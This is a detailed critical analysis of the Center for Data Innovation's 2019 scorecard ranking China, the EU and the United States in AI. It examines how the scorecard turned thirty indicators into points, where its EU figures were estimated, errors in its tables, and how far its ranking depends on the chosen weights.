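# The Center for Data Innovation's 2019 Scorecard "Who Is Winning the AI Race: China, the EU or the United States?"

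## What the report compared and how it scored the three regions

In August 2019 the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, published *Who Is Winning the AI Race* (Castro, McLaughlin and Chivot, 2019), which compared the artificial intelligence (AI) strength of China, the European Union (EU) and the United States. It counted the United Kingdom among the EU's 28 member states. The report combined 30 indicators, such as the number of AI papers each region produced in a year, into one score out of 100. The United States came first with 44.2 points, China second with 32.3 and the EU third with 23.5. A second score, adjusted mostly for the size of each region's workforce, widened the American lead and moved the EU ahead of China. The Center compared the regions again in January 2021, and the United States still held a substantial lead (ITIF, *Who Is Winning the AI Race*, 2021).

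A composite index is a single score made by weighting and adding many indicators. The same raw counts can give quite different scores under a different scoring rule, so anyone using the 44.2 score has to know how the report converted counts into points.

### The authors and their institution

The Center is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a nonprofit that Robert Atkinson founded in 2006. ITIF (2013) announced the Center in July 2013, with Daniel Castro as director. In 2019 Castro was still director and was also a vice president of ITIF. He succeeded Atkinson as ITIF's president on May 4, 2026, according to ITIF (2026). Michael McLaughlin was a research analyst with a master's degree specializing in data journalism, and ITIF named him as the lead author in its press release for the report's launch. Eline Chivot, a senior policy analyst, worked on European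 technology policy from Brussels.

ITIF describes innovation as "almost always a force for good" and holds that growth is usually highest when for-profit companies, including large corporations, compete with relatively few restrictions. It wants regulation to keep costs for innovators as low as possible and to treat firms alike whatever their size. It also supports limited state action, such as support for research and skills. The policy recommendations at the end of the scorecard are consistent with these views. Castro and colleagues urge the EU to reform its rules so that firms can make more use of data for AI, and they ask Congress and the administration to caution US regulators against treating the mere possession of large amounts of data as anticompetitive.

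Corporations, foundations and individuals fund ITIF. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2019) reports $3.95 million in contributions and grants out of $4.06 million in revenue for the year ending in February 2019. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Intel, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia among the donors of more than $10,000, but it covers a recent fiscal year, so it doesn't establish who gave in 2019. Some of these companies also appear in the scorecard as evidence of American strength. Its web version, the Center for Data Innovation's *Who Is Winning the AI Race*, lists Alphabet, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook (now Meta) among the leading buyers of AI firms.

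The Center's outlook doesn't make a count of supercomputers wrong, but it can more easily affect the parts of the report that required judgment, such as the weights and the indicator for regulatory barriers. The Center ranked China first and the EU last on that indicator and made it worth 5 points, the highest weight any indicator carries.

### The policy setting and the case for a race

By then, all three governments had declared that they wanted to lead in AI. China's State Council issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on July 20, 2017 (English text in DigiChina's *Full Translation*, 2017). According to the OECD's *National New Generation AI Plan*, the goals were to match competitors by 2020, lead the world in some AI fields by 2025 and become the primary center of AI innovation by 2030. The European Commission presented a coordinated plan on December 7, 2018.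 Its *Communication* (2018) covers joint action on investment, data, talent and trust, and aims to make Europe the world-leading region for "cutting-edge, ethical and secure AI."

The American counterpart was Executive Order 13859, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which the Trump administration issued on February 11, 2019. It starts from the premise that the United States already led the world in AI research, development and deployment, and treats keeping that lead as a matter of economic and national security. ITIF lists an AI executive order by President Trump among its own results and says it reflects the Center's advocacy for more federal support of the US AI industry, so the Center was taking part in the policy debate it was scoring.

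Castro and colleagues chose China, the EU and the United States because they were the largest economies and, in absolute terms, consistently outperformed their peers in the scorecard's six categories. That may be true of whole categories, but it isn't true of every indicator. Of the ten semiconductor companies that spent the most on research and development (R&D) in 2017, five were American and none were Chinese or European. The other five must have come from elsewhere, so at least one economy outside the comparison had more of these companies than China or the EU.

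"Who Is Winning the AI Race" argues that countries can lose the race commercially and militarily, contrary to the view that innovation produces only winners. Commercially, countries whose firms fail to build successful AI products risk losing global market share, and countries slow to adopt AI will lose share in industries from finance to mining. The report quotes Andrew Moore, then head of Google Cloud AI, who said that this part of the contest will decide "who will be the Googles, Amazons, and Apples in 2030." Militarily, a country that underinvests in AI R&D puts its security at risk, and with it its geopolitical influence.

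"Who Is Winning the AI Race" describes rivalry in markets and security but shared gains in science, because university research spreads across borders, much AI work is open, and advances in health, education or the environment can help everyone. Its main example is a diagnostic system that Chinese and American researchers built together. They trained it on the health records of 600,000 Chinese patients, and it diagnosed childhood asthma with more than 90 percent accuracy and gastrointestinal disease with 87 percent. Another example is Google's use in rural India of an AI tool that detects a form of eye disease caused by diabetes. Critics have still objected to the race framing. The distinction between rivalry and shared gains also matters for the scores, because the scoring rule treats every indicator as a contest.

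### From counts to points

Firms that develop AI have no standard industrial classification, so it is hard to compare countries using ordinary economic statistics. Castro and colleagues therefore assembled their own indicators in six categories and gave a reason for each. Talent lets a country build AI systems and teach future researchers. Research extends what AI can do. Development, meaning companies and investment in them, provides the foundation for an industry. Adoption helps organizations learn to use AI and creates demand for domestic suppliers. Data is the input for machine learning. Hardware reduces dependence on other countries, which Castro and colleagues thought might matter more because of the US-China trade dispute.

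Each indicator has a weight of 2 to 5 points, which the authors set by their own assessment of its importance to national success in AI. The 30 weights add up to 100. The rule for dividing an indicator's points among the regions is the same nearly everywhere:

$$\text{score} = \text{weight} \times \frac{\text{region's value}}{\text{sum of the three regions' values}}$$

The result is the region's proportional score on that indicator. (The authors use the phrase for the fraction alone, before the weight comes in.)

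The report illustrates its scoring with the number of supercomputers in the world's top 500. China had 219, the EU 92 and the United States 116, for a total of 427. China's share is 219 ÷ 427, or about 0.51; the EU's is 0.22 and the US share is 0.27. The indicator has a weight of 2, so each share is doubled, giving China about 1.0 point, the EU 0.4 and the United States 0.5. The scores within each category add up to a category score, and the six category scores add up to the total.

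Under this rule, an indicator's influence depends on both its weight and how unequal the three values are. Field-weighted citation impact, which compares the citations a region's papers receive with the world average, has a weight of 4. But averages rarely differ much. The United States had 1.8, the EU 1.2 and China 0.9, so the United States scored only 0.9 points more than China on this indicator. Highly cited AI patent families (groups of filings in several jurisdictions for the same invention) have a weight of only 3, but the United States had 28,031 and China had 691. The American lead there was 2.6 points, almost three times as large (both differences calculated here from the published scores).

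Electronic health records, mapping data, genetic data and regulatory barriers were hard to count, so the report ranked the regions on each using both quantitative and qualitative evidence. It gave 3 points for first place, 2 for second and 1 for third, then put these points through the same formula. Because the points always add up to 6, first place receives half of the weight, second place a third and third place a sixth. On regulatory barriers, which has a weight of 5, China received 2.5 points, the United States 1.7 and the EU 0.8. The size of a region's lead does not affect its score under this method, which determines 11 of the 100 points in the absolute score, all of them in the data category.

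The two adoption indicators are also labeled "Rank" in the published table, but their scores did not come from the 3-2-1 rule. According to an endnote, the Scorecard multiplied the percentage of firms adopting or piloting AI in each region, from a Boston Consulting Group survey, by the size of the region's labor force. It used the products in the ordinary formula but did not print them, because it was unclear how well the survey represented firms of different sizes. China received 7.7 of the 10 adoption points this way, and would have received 5.0 under the 3-2-1 rule (calculated here).

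### The two sets of scores

The absolute score, the one behind the headline, rests mostly on totals that ignore a region's size.

| Category | Weight | China | EU | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Talent | 15 | 2.1 | 6.2 | 6.7 |
| Research | 15 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 7.6 |
| Development | 25 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 14.9 |
| Adoption | 10 | 7.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Data | 25 | 11.6 | 5.4 | 8.1 |
| Hardware | 10 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 6.0 |
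| Total | 100 | 32.3 | 23.5 | 44.2 |

(The American column adds up to 44.3, and the three data scores to 25.1, because of rounding.)

The United States led in four categories and China in adoption and data. The United States finished 11.9 points ahead of China overall, with a lead of 10.1 points in development alone (calculated here). The EU scored higher than China in talent and, narrowly, in research and in development. China still placed second overall because it led the EU by 6.4 points in adoption, 6.2 in data and 1.0 in hardware (calculated here).

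For the size-adjusted score, Castro and colleagues replaced most totals with percentages or figures per worker or per person, then applied the same formula and weights. The United States rose to 58.2 points and the EU to 24.3, while China fell to 17.5. On the supercomputer indicator, for example, China drops from first place to last because its 219 machines come to 2.8 per 10 million workers, compared with 3.7 in the EU and 7.1 in the United States.

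The tables imply a workforce of roughly 786 million in China, 249 million in the EU and 165 million in the United States (calculated here from the numbers of AI researchers in total and per million workers). Because these differences are so large, the results depend heavily on the choice between absolute and per-worker scores. For example, the survey figures show 22 percent of American firms adopting AI, compared with an estimated 18 percent of European firms. But the United States came last on the absolute indicator, which multiplies the adoption rate by the number of workers, because the EU has a larger workforce.

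Neither score is purely absolute or purely per-worker, because citation impact and the four ranked data indicators, which together account for 15 of the 100 points, enter both in the same form. Which score is better depends on the question. Total computing power or total investment seems more relevant to what a region can bring to a military or commercial contest, while a per-worker figure better reflects how intensively an economy develops and uses AI. The report leads with the absolute score, which fits its interest in a race.

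### What a point means

The proportional scores depend on each region's share of the combined total for China, the EU and the United States. If all three doubled their supercomputers, papers and investment, their scores on those indicators would not change. A region's score can rise only if the score of at least one other region falls. For example, suppose the United States had 50 more of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, all displacing machines from countries outside the comparison. China would still have 219, but its score on the indicator would fall from 1.03 to 0.92 (calculated here). The formula therefore makes even the research category zero-sum, although the authors argue that science is not.

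The United States' score of 44.2 is its share of the 100 points divided among the three regions, not 44 percent of some full AI capability. To reach 100, a region would need the other two to have nothing on any indicator, and even then the 3-2-1 rule would prevent it, because first place earns only half the points. An equal split would give each region 33.3 points. The United States scored about 11 points above that, China 1 point below and the EU almost 10 below (calculated here).

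The shares also leave out the rest of the world. The three regions held 427 of the top 500 supercomputers, and the remaining 73 have no effect on the score. The omission is larger in semiconductor R&D, where the United States had five of the top ten companies and received all 2 points because the other five did not count.

A single set of scores can't show how fast a region is improving, so Castro and colleagues based their conclusion that China was rapidly catching up on separate data over time. China's citation impact, for example, rose every year from 0.71 in 2012 to 0.94 in 2016, while the American figure in 2016 was almost the same as in 2009.

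## The thirty indicators and the estimates behind them

The scoring formula does not adjust for data quality. It treats a count from the list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers the same way as an adoption rate for 28 countries that ITIF extrapolated from three. Most of the estimates are for the EU, because many data providers covered single countries or a wider Europe and had no figure for the EU itself. By this report's count, nine indicators, worth 37 of the 100 points, use an imputed EU figure.

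| Indicator | Weight | EU figure | Basis of the estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI researchers | 5 | 43,064 | Line fitted to 14 countries (R² 0.87) |
| Top researchers by h-index | 5 | 5,787 | Line fitted to 10 countries (R² 0.56) |
| Where top researchers earned their PhDs | 2 | 21% | Line fitted to 7 countries (R² 0.99) |
| AI papers | 5 | 14,776 | Total for 44 European and associated countries, less an estimate for 16 of them |
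| Firms adopting AI | 5 | 18% | Line fitted to 3 countries (R² 0.99) |
| Firms piloting AI | 5 | 26% | US rate reduced by 12 percent |
| Mobile payment users | 3 | 44.7 million | UK and Germany, scaled up by population |
| Internet of Things data | 3 | 53 million terabytes | Share of a total for Europe, the Middle East and Africa |
| Productivity data | 4 | 583 million terabytes | Share of a total for Europe, the Middle East and Africa |

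R² is the share of the variation between countries that a fitted line accounts for, so 1 would be a perfect fit. To their credit, the authors published the inputs and method for all nine estimates, and the fitted equation for each of the four regressions. A reader can therefore redo most of the arithmetic, which reveals several of the problems described below.

### Talent

The United States finished only 0.5 points ahead of the EU in talent (calculated here). One of the two largest indicators counts AI researchers, meaning people who published a journal article or held a patent on an AI topic between 2007 and 2017. A 2018 report from Tsinghua University in Beijing supplied the numbers for individual countries, including 28,536 for the United States and 18,232 for China. For the EU, ITIF fitted a line to the 14 countries for which it had both researchers and AI papers:

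$$\text{researchers} = 5.09 \times \text{papers} + 1{,}562.5$$

The EU's 8,157 papers then give about 43,000 researchers. (This paper count comes from a narrow keyword search that covered more countries. The research category uses a broader search, which is why the EU has 14,776 papers there.)

Applying a line fitted to single countries to a bloc of 28 is risky. The chart of the fit stops at 5,000 papers, so the EU lies far outside the range of the data. ITIF also added the constant, 1,562.5, only once, as if the EU were one country. Applying the line to each member state and adding up the results would include the constant 28 times and give about 85,000 researchers (calculated here). That is surely too high, since small countries with few papers are unlikely to have 1,500 AI researchers each, but the equation provides no basis for choosing between the two answers.

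The EU's first place on this indicator doesn't depend on the line, though. Germany, the United Kingdom, France, Spain and Italy together had 33,516 researchers in the Tsinghua data, more than the United States. Using only those five countries would lower the EU's score from 2.4 points to 2.1 (both calculated here).

The other five-point indicator counts researchers in the top 10 percent worldwide by h-index, a measure of both output and influence. A researcher with an h-index of 10 has published 10 papers with at least 10 citations each. The EU had an estimated 5,787 such researchers, the United States 5,158 and China 977. Here the line accounts for only 56 percent of the variation among 10 countries, which is a weak basis for an estimate. But the same five member states had 5,111 top researchers, 47 fewer than the United States, and ITIF argues that the other 23 members must have had enough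 to close the gap. That seems right, though the size of the EU's lead is a guess.

The United States won the category on the remaining two indicators. Element AI, a start-up, tracked the authors who published at 21 leading AI conferences in 2018 and found 10,295 in the United States, 4,840 in the EU and 2,525 in China. It also found that 44 percent of these authors earned their PhDs in the United States and 11 percent in China, compared with the estimated 21 percent for the EU. The conference count mattered most and gave the United States a 0.9-point lead over the EU (calculated here).

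Element AI assigned researchers to the country where their employer had its headquarters, so a Microsoft researcher in Beijing or Cambridge counted as American. Reassigning about 1,350 of the 10,295 researchers counted as American to the EU would have put the EU first in talent, by this report's calculation. It is unknown whether that many worked in the EU for American companies, and counting by workplace would also move some employees of European companies to the American total. Still, the category's winner depends partly on whether researchers are counted by where they work or by where their employer is based.

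### Research

The United States scored about twice as many research points as either rival, but little of that lead comes from academic research. China published the most AI papers in 2017 (15,199), followed by the EU (14,776) and the United States (10,287).

China's narrow lead over the EU in AI papers published in 2017 depends on an estimate. Elsevier counted 17,211 papers that year from 44 European countries, 16 of them outside the EU. To remove those 16, ITIF took the number of papers they had published from 1998 to 2017, assumed that 9 percent appeared in 2017, the same share as for all 44 countries, and subtracted the resulting 2,435 papers. If the 16 countries actually published about 17 percent fewer papers than estimated, the EU would have come first, by this report's calculation. ITIF's 2021 update contradicts the 2017 ranking, saying that 2018 was the first year in almost a decade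 in which China published more AI papers than the EU. The two counts are so close that which one is higher hardly affects the score.

In 2016, the United States had a field-weighted citation impact of 1.83, meaning 83 percent more citations than the world average of 1.00. The EU had 1.20 and China 0.94. ITIF warns that self-citation may inflate China's figure.

An average also doesn't account for how many papers a country publishes. ITIF cites an analysis by the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a US research institute, in which the United States accounted for 29 percent of the most-cited tenth of AI papers in 2018 and China for 26.5 percent. The two countries were much closer by that measure than by their averages of 1.83 and 0.94.

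The other two indicators cover corporate R&D. Of the 100 software and computer services firms that spent the most on R&D, 62 were American, 13 European and 12 Chinese. In a wider group of 268 such firms, those headquartered in the United States spent $77.4 billion, those in China $11.8 billion and those in the EU $10.1 billion. These two indicators account for 3.7 points of the United States' 3.8-point lead over the EU in this category, because the differences in papers and citation impact almost canceled each other out (all calculated here).

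The spending figures cover all software R&D because companies rarely report AI separately. ITIF acknowledges that they are a proxy. The proxy works only if AI makes up a similar share of software R&D in each region, and ITIF doesn't test this assumption in the scorecard. The figures also omit AI research at manufacturers such as Germany's Siemens, which had applied for more neural-network patents than any other organization, according to patent data ITIF cites elsewhere in the scorecard. They exclude government R&D too, because governments define AI research differently and some don't separate public from private money. Both indicators describe largely the same firms, so a handful of very large American companies influence 6 of the 15 points.

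### Development

The United States led all seven development indicators. Its lead over China was narrowest in venture capital and private equity funding, where American AI firms received $16.9 billion in 2017 and 2018, Chinese firms $13.5 billion and European firms $2.8 billion. About 20 percent of the deals had no published size, so ITIF gave each of them the median deal size for its region and year. These estimates matter little, since in 2018 they added roughly $0.4 billion to a known American total of $10.3 billion.

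The choice of years matters more, because Chinese firms raised more than American firms in 2017 ($8.1 billion against $6.2 billion) but only half as much in 2018. Four very large deals made up more than half of the Chinese total for 2017, so combining the two years was a sensible way to keep those deals from deciding the result. American firms also led in the number of funding deals (1,270, against 660 in the EU and 390 in China) and in acquisitions of AI firms since 2000 (526, against 139 in the EU and 9 in China).

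Counts of AI companies vary widely by source. For start-ups, ITIF used a count by the consultancy Roland Berger and the investment firm Asgard of 1,393 in the United States, 726 in the EU and 383 in China. For firms with at least $1 million in funding, it used the business database Crunchbase, which listed 1,727 in the United States, 762 in the EU and 224 in China. In an endnote, ITIF cites Tsinghua University's count of 2,028 AI enterprises in the United States and 1,011 in China as confirmation that the United States was ahead.

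All three counts put the United States ahead of China, but its lead is about 2 to 1 in the Tsinghua count, 3.6 to 1 in the start-up count and 7.7 to 1 in Crunchbase (calculated here). The difference may come partly from definitions, since Tsinghua's count had no funding threshold, and partly from Crunchbase's poor coverage of Chinese firms. Under proportional scoring the size of a lead determines the points, so evidence that confirms only the order isn't enough to confirm the scores. The label "AI firm" is also loose. ITIF cites a study by the investor MMC Ventures, which found that AI was material to the value proposition of only 60 percent of the European firms that Crunchbase listed under AI.

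Highly cited patent families contributed more than any other indicator to the American lead over both rivals, adding 2.4 points to the lead over the EU (calculated here). The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, supplied the data. From 1960 to 2018, applicants filed 28,031 of these families at the US patent office, 2,985 at European offices and 691 at the Chinese office. ITIF chose highly cited patents because many Chinese patents are of poor quality. Applicants who started with a US filing sought protection abroad for 32 percent of their AI patents, while those who started with a Chinese filing did so for only 4 percent.

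The indicator counts each patent under the office that received it, and companies seek patents where they expect to sell. The number of filings in a country may therefore reflect the size of its market more than its research capacity. ITIF acknowledges that the figures show where applicants filed, not where they were located, but says most applicants file first in the country where they are based.

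That makes the indicator more credible, but it doesn't show how many of the 28,031 families came from American applicants. ITIF's list of the leading AI patent applicants in 20 fields includes Sony, Toyota and Samsung, and any highly cited family those companies filed in the United States would add to the American count. The long period also favors the United States, because older patents have had more time to collect citations and Chinese AI research is young. Only 25 percent of China's AI researchers had more than ten years of experience, compared with nearly 50 percent in the United States.

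The scorecard's other patent indicator provides a partial check on this. It counts applications under the Patent Cooperation Treaty, an international filing route. ITIF says that missing applicant addresses probably lowered these numbers, which suggests that applications are assigned to countries by the applicant's location. The United States had 1,863 applications, China 1,085 and the EU 1,074. By this report's calculation, the US lead over China is 1.7 to 1 on this indicator and about 41 to 1 for highly cited families. The two indicators also select for quality differently, so filing location can't explain the whole difference between the ratios, but it is a good reason to distrust the larger one.

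### Adoption

China clearly led both adoption indicators. A 2018 Boston Consulting Group survey of more than 2,700 managers in seven countries found that 32 percent of Chinese firms were adopting AI and 53 percent were piloting it, compared with 22 and 29 percent of American firms. Converting these rates into numbers of workers widened China's lead.

The survey covered three EU members, Austria, France and Germany. To estimate adoption across the EU, ITIF fitted a straight line relating each country's adoption rate (13, 20 and 20 percent) to the share of its firms that analyzed big data (6, 16 and 15 percent). It then used the EU's big-data share of 12 percent to get an adoption rate of 18 percent. The R² of 0.99 is weak support for this estimate, because a straight line will almost always fit three points closely when two of them nearly coincide. In effect, the estimate is drawn between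 Austria and the nearly identical pair of France and Germany, with no adoption data from the United Kingdom or from southern or eastern Europe.

The method could not be used for piloting because all three surveyed countries had a rate of 29 percent, which left no variation to fit a line to. The United States had the same rate. ITIF set the EU's rate at 25.5 percent because a McKinsey analysis had found European firms typically 12 percent behind American ones in adopting big data and machine learning. The three surveyed countries may well have been ahead of the EU average, but the EU's lower rate comes from this estimate, since the only direct evidence in the scorecard showed no gap in piloting.

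A separate Boston Consulting Group survey of individuals also supports China's first place. In it, 31 percent of Chinese respondents said that their workplace already used some AI tools, compared with 24 percent in the United States and between 15 and 20 percent in four large European countries. The main survey's results still call for caution, because the combined share of firms adopting or piloting AI differed by up to 32 percentage points between American industries but by only 6 between Chinese ones. ITIF suggests that the Chinese answers were so uniform because enthusiasm for AI had spread through Chinese culture, but the way the survey selected or questioned Chinese managers could also explain it.

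### Data

ITIF concedes that there is no straightforward way to measure the amount or value of the data available for AI in a region, so it measures activities that generate data. Two of these proxies put China ahead in the category. China had 394 million fixed broadband subscriptions, against 176 million in the EU and 110 million in the United States. It also had 525 million users of mobile payments, against 45 million in the EU and 55 million in the United States. Mobile payments gave China a 2.3-point lead over the United States and broadband a 1.7-point lead, which together exceed its 3.5-point lead in the category (calculated here).

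Both proxies are weak. Mobile payment users are people who pay at a shop with a phone or similar device. A customer who pays by card also leaves a record of the time, place and amount, so the indicator partly measures a preference for phones over cards. A broadband subscription usually serves a whole household. In the 2021 update, ITIF added that smaller European households (2.3 people on average, compared with 2.9 in China and 2.6 in the United States) probably inflate the EU's count. Neither indicator shows which companies hold the data. American firms collect much of theirs abroad. Facebook had more than 2 billion users, according to the 2019 scorecard, compared with 1.1 billion for China's WeChat.

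The next two indicators cover data from the Internet of Things (connected devices such as sensors) and "productivity data," a combination of big data and metadata. The market research firm International Data Corporation had estimated how much new data each region generated in 2018, but its breakdown by type was from 2015. ITIF multiplied the 2018 totals by the 2015 shares, so its estimates don't reflect any change in the shares between those years. For the United States, 6.9 billion terabytes times 1 percent gave 69 million terabytes of Internet of Things data.

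The small percentages are also sensitive to rounding. If 1 percent is a rounded figure, the true share could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 percent, which would put the American total between about 35 million and 104 million terabytes (calculated here). China's 152 million terabytes would probably still come first, but the published numbers look far more precise than they are. The source combined Europe, the Middle East and Africa, so ITIF estimated the EU's portion. It assigned the EU 28 percent of the region's Internet of Things data, based on the EU's share of mobile subscriptions, and 68 percent of the productivity data, based on its share of GDP. The United States led in productivity data with 966 million terabytes, ahead of China with 684 million.

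Three of the ranked indicators put the United States first, and the evidence behind them is uneven:

- **Health records.** American primary care doctors were no more likely to use electronic records than German ones (84 percent in both countries) and less likely than Swedish, Dutch or British ones. ITIF ranked the United States first because qualitative evidence suggested that sharing records was even harder in the EU and China, although only 30 percent of American hospitals could find, send and receive them.
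- **Genetic data.** More than 15 million American consumers had bought genetic testing kits by 2017, compared with 300,000 in China. ITIF placed the EU last because France and Germany, with about 30 percent of its population, banned direct sales of such tests.
- **Mapping.** Detailed elevation data was available or in progress for 45 percent of the United States. Six EU members, with about 15 percent of the bloc's territory, gave the public complete access. For China, ITIF had only the fact that 14 entities held a mapping license.

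The regulatory barriers indicator, which put China first and the EU last, is the authors' own judgment of how far each region's rules restrict the collection and use of data. They fault the EU for its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018 and requires organizations to specify their purposes for collecting data and to collect only what they need for those purposes. ITIF argues that the law creates an artificial scarcity of data, because companies often can't know in advance which data will prove valuable, and much of the value comes from combining datasets or reusing them for something new.

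The United States came second because its privacy rules, such as those for medical and educational records, apply to particular sectors or states and had restricted companies less. China's 2018 national standard was also demanding on paper, with similar limits on purpose and quantity, but it wasn't legally enforceable. Its drafters had meant it to be friendlier to business than the GDPR, and anecdotal evidence suggested that Chinese companies faced fewer restrictions in practice. The Scorecard adds that Chinese regulators had begun to enforce existing laws more strictly.

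The GDPR plausibly restricted the use of data more than American law did, but the support for the claimed harm is thin. ITIF mainly cites its own May 2019 paper, which called for reform of the GDPR, for its statements about the law's effects on companies. ITIF also counts every restriction as a loss and ignores the possibility that privacy protection makes people more willing to share their data. It does disclose that removing this indicator leaves the order within the data category unchanged.

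### Hardware

By this report's calculation, more than half of the American hardware lead over China came from one indicator, the number of companies among the top 10 for semiconductor R&D. The United States received both of the points available. This cutoff is crude because a company in eleventh place counts for nothing. The EU did have a semiconductor industry, with two of the top 15 firms by sales, compared with six for the United States and one for China.

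ITIF also counted the firms that design AI chips and found 55 in the United States, 26 in China and 12 in the EU. It searched Crunchbase and a public list on GitHub, then checked company websites and articles to exclude firms that showed no sign of designing such chips. The method is careful, but a new start-up counts the same as Nvidia, which dominated the market for the graphics processors used in AI.

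China had the most supercomputers in the top 500, but the American machines were faster on average and provided 38 percent of total performance, compared with China's 30 percent. Supercomputer counts are a poor measure of independence from foreign suppliers, which was ITIF's reason for including hardware. The same chapter reports that the American company Intel had developed 96 percent of the processors in the top 500, so most of China's machines must have run on American chips.

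### Errors in the tables

The detailed supercomputer table in ITIF's scorecard lists 116 machines for the EU and 92 for the United States, but the table of scores has these numbers the other way around. The per-worker figures fit the table of scores, so the scores use the right numbers. The scorecard also gives EU software R&D as $10.1 billion in one place and $10.5 billion in another. The per-worker figure fits $10.5 billion, but the score uses $10.1 billion. Correcting this would add only about 0.01 points (calculated here).

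The Scorecard's text gives China 4 highly cited patents per million workers, but its table gives 0.9, which matches the raw count. The adoption appendix lists France twice among the surveyed countries and omits the United States. The appendix on productivity data starts from 190 million terabytes for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, but that figure belongs to the Internet of Things estimate. Reproducing the published EU result requires a starting figure of about 855 million terabytes (calculated here).

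## How far the ranking depends on its weights

ITIF set the weights by its own judgment, which it would have had to do even with perfect data. It doesn't explain individual weights, such as why AI papers are worth 5 points and highly cited patent families 3. It tests only one change to the weights, removing the indicator for regulatory barriers.

Readers can test other weights using the published tables. The alternative scores in this section are this report's own calculations, mostly from ITIF's rounded category scores, so they could be off by 0.1 or 0.2 points.

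### Other weights, same data

Dividing a region's score in a category by the category's weight gives the region's share of that category. China's 2.1 out of 15 talent points, for example, is a share of 0.14. If all six categories had the same weight, China's total would be the average of its six shares, in the order talent, research, development, adoption, data and hardware:

$$100 \times \frac{0.140 + 0.240 + 0.192 + 0.770 + 0.464 + 0.250}{6} \approx 34.3$$

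The table shows this and several other changes. Every row except the first is calculated here.

| Weights | Points available | China | EU | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As published | 100 | 32.3 | 23.5 | 44.2 |
| Six equal categories | 100 | 34.3 | 22.9 | 42.9 |
| Thirty equal indicators | 100 | 29.4 | 22.5 | 48.1 |
| No regulatory barriers | 95 | 29.8 | 22.7 | 42.5 |
| No adoption | 90 | 24.6 | 22.2 | 43.2 |
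| Development and adoption swapped | 100 | 41.0 | 22.3 | 36.9 |
| Same swap, adoption scored by percentages | 100 | 33.5 | 25.0 | 41.6 |

The ranking is the same whether categories or indicators are weighted equally, but the American lead over China is less than 9 points with equal category weights and almost 19 with equal indicator weights. Equal indicator weights favor the categories in which the United States is strongest, because development has seven indicators and hardware has five, while adoption has only two. Equal weighting is therefore not a neutral default, since the result depends on how many indicators the scorecard happens to include in each category.

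The United States also stays first if any single category is removed. The result is closest without the development category, when the United States leads China by 29.3 to 27.5 out of 75 points (calculated here).

China's second place is less secure. By my calculations, its lead over the EU falls from 8.8 points to 2.4 without the adoption category, and to 2.6 without the data category. Without either, the EU would lead by 16.8 to 13.0. Nine of the EU's figures are estimates, so I wouldn't put much trust in a gap of 2 or 3 points.

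China takes first place if development and adoption trade weights, so that development is worth 10 points and adoption 25. China's 4.8 development points shrink to 1.9 and its 7.7 adoption points grow to 19.3, while the American scores become 6.0 and 2.5. In the same order of categories as before, the totals are:

$$\text{China: } 2.1 + 3.6 + 1.9 + 19.3 + 11.6 + 2.5 = 41.0$$

$$\text{United States: } 6.7 + 7.6 + 6.0 + 2.5 + 8.1 + 6.0 = 36.9$$

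The United States would lose its lead and fall into a tie only if about 11 points moved from development to adoption, cutting development from 25 points to 14 and raising adoption from 10 to 21 (calculated here). Small disagreements about the weights therefore don't change which region ranks first.

ITIF warns that late adopters of AI will lose ground, and it cites an estimate that adoption could add $13 trillion to global output by 2030. It also quotes the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who thinks the current "age of implementation" suits China because putting AI to use takes many skilled researchers and practitioners, not necessarily the very best. Someone who agreed with Lee could reasonably give adoption more weight than the number of start-ups and patents.

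ITIF's scale caps each indicator at 5 points, and both adoption indicators are already worth 5. The adoption category could therefore have been worth more than 10 points only if ITIF had found more ways to measure adoption. The category's low weight may partly reflect a shortage of data.

The United States' first place is harder to overturn in the size-adjusted ranking, because it leads every category there except adoption. The same swap would give the United States about 51 points, the EU 25 and China 24 (this report's calculation). China can therefore overtake the United States this way only in the absolute score.

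### Why adoption matters so much

China gets 77 percent of the adoption points, its largest share in any category. Most of this comes from the size of its workforce, because the absolute score multiplies each region's adoption rates from the survey of managers by its labor force.

ITIF published the resulting numbers in its 2021 update: 252 million workers in China, 44 million in the EU and 36 million in the United States. China's adoption rate was about 1.5 times the American rate, but its workforce was almost 5 times as large, so its final number was 7 times the American one (ratios calculated here). On the piloting indicator, the numbers were 417 million, 64 million and 48 million.

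If firms in all three regions had adopted and piloted AI at the same rates, China would still have received about 6.6 of the 10 points, the EU 2.1 and the United States 1.4, because the points would have been divided in proportion to their workforces (calculated here). The survey results raised China's score only to 7.7.

There is a case for counting workers, because at the same adoption rate a large country has a larger market for AI products than a small one, and more people gaining experience with them. But multiplying the percentage of firms that use AI by the labor force gives the number of workers in those firms only if they employ that same percentage of the labor force. If large firms adopt AI more often than small ones, the result is too low. The labor force also includes people who don't work for any firm, such as the unemployed and many farmers and other self-employed people, which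 raises the result. These errors could differ considerably between China and the United States.

The size-adjusted score uses the percentages directly and gives China 4.7 adoption points, the United States 2.9 and the EU 2.4. With these points in the absolute score and the published weights unchanged, the United States would total 46.1, China 29.3 and the EU 24.6 (calculated here). Swapping the weights of development and adoption would then no longer put China first, and the United States would lead it by 41.6 to 33.5, as the last row of the table shows.

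China could therefore rank first only if adoption were given much more weight and measured by the size of the workforce. The unit of measurement matters as much here as the weight, though weights get more attention in discussions of composite indices.

### The 2021 update as a second test

ITIF updated the scores with new data within 18 months, and they hardly changed. In January 2021 it gave the United States 44.6 points, China 32.0 and the EU 23.3, all within 0.4 points of their 2019 totals. The 2019 result therefore does not appear to be an accident of timing.

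ITIF's update is weaker evidence of a stable ranking than it seems, because 55 of the 100 points (calculated here) come from indicators carried over without new data. ITIF updated 15 indicators and added one, but it kept the old figures for talent, adoption, patent counts and much of the data category.

ITIF changed the weights only in the research category. It added a 2-point indicator for how often people download a region's AI papers compared with similar papers elsewhere. To make room, it cut papers from 5 points to 4.5, citation impact from 4 to 3 and the count of top software firms by R&D spending from 3 to 2.5. These changes slightly helped China. With the new data but the old weights and indicators, the United States would have scored about 7.4 in research and China 4.0, rather than 7.2 and 4.1 (calculated here).

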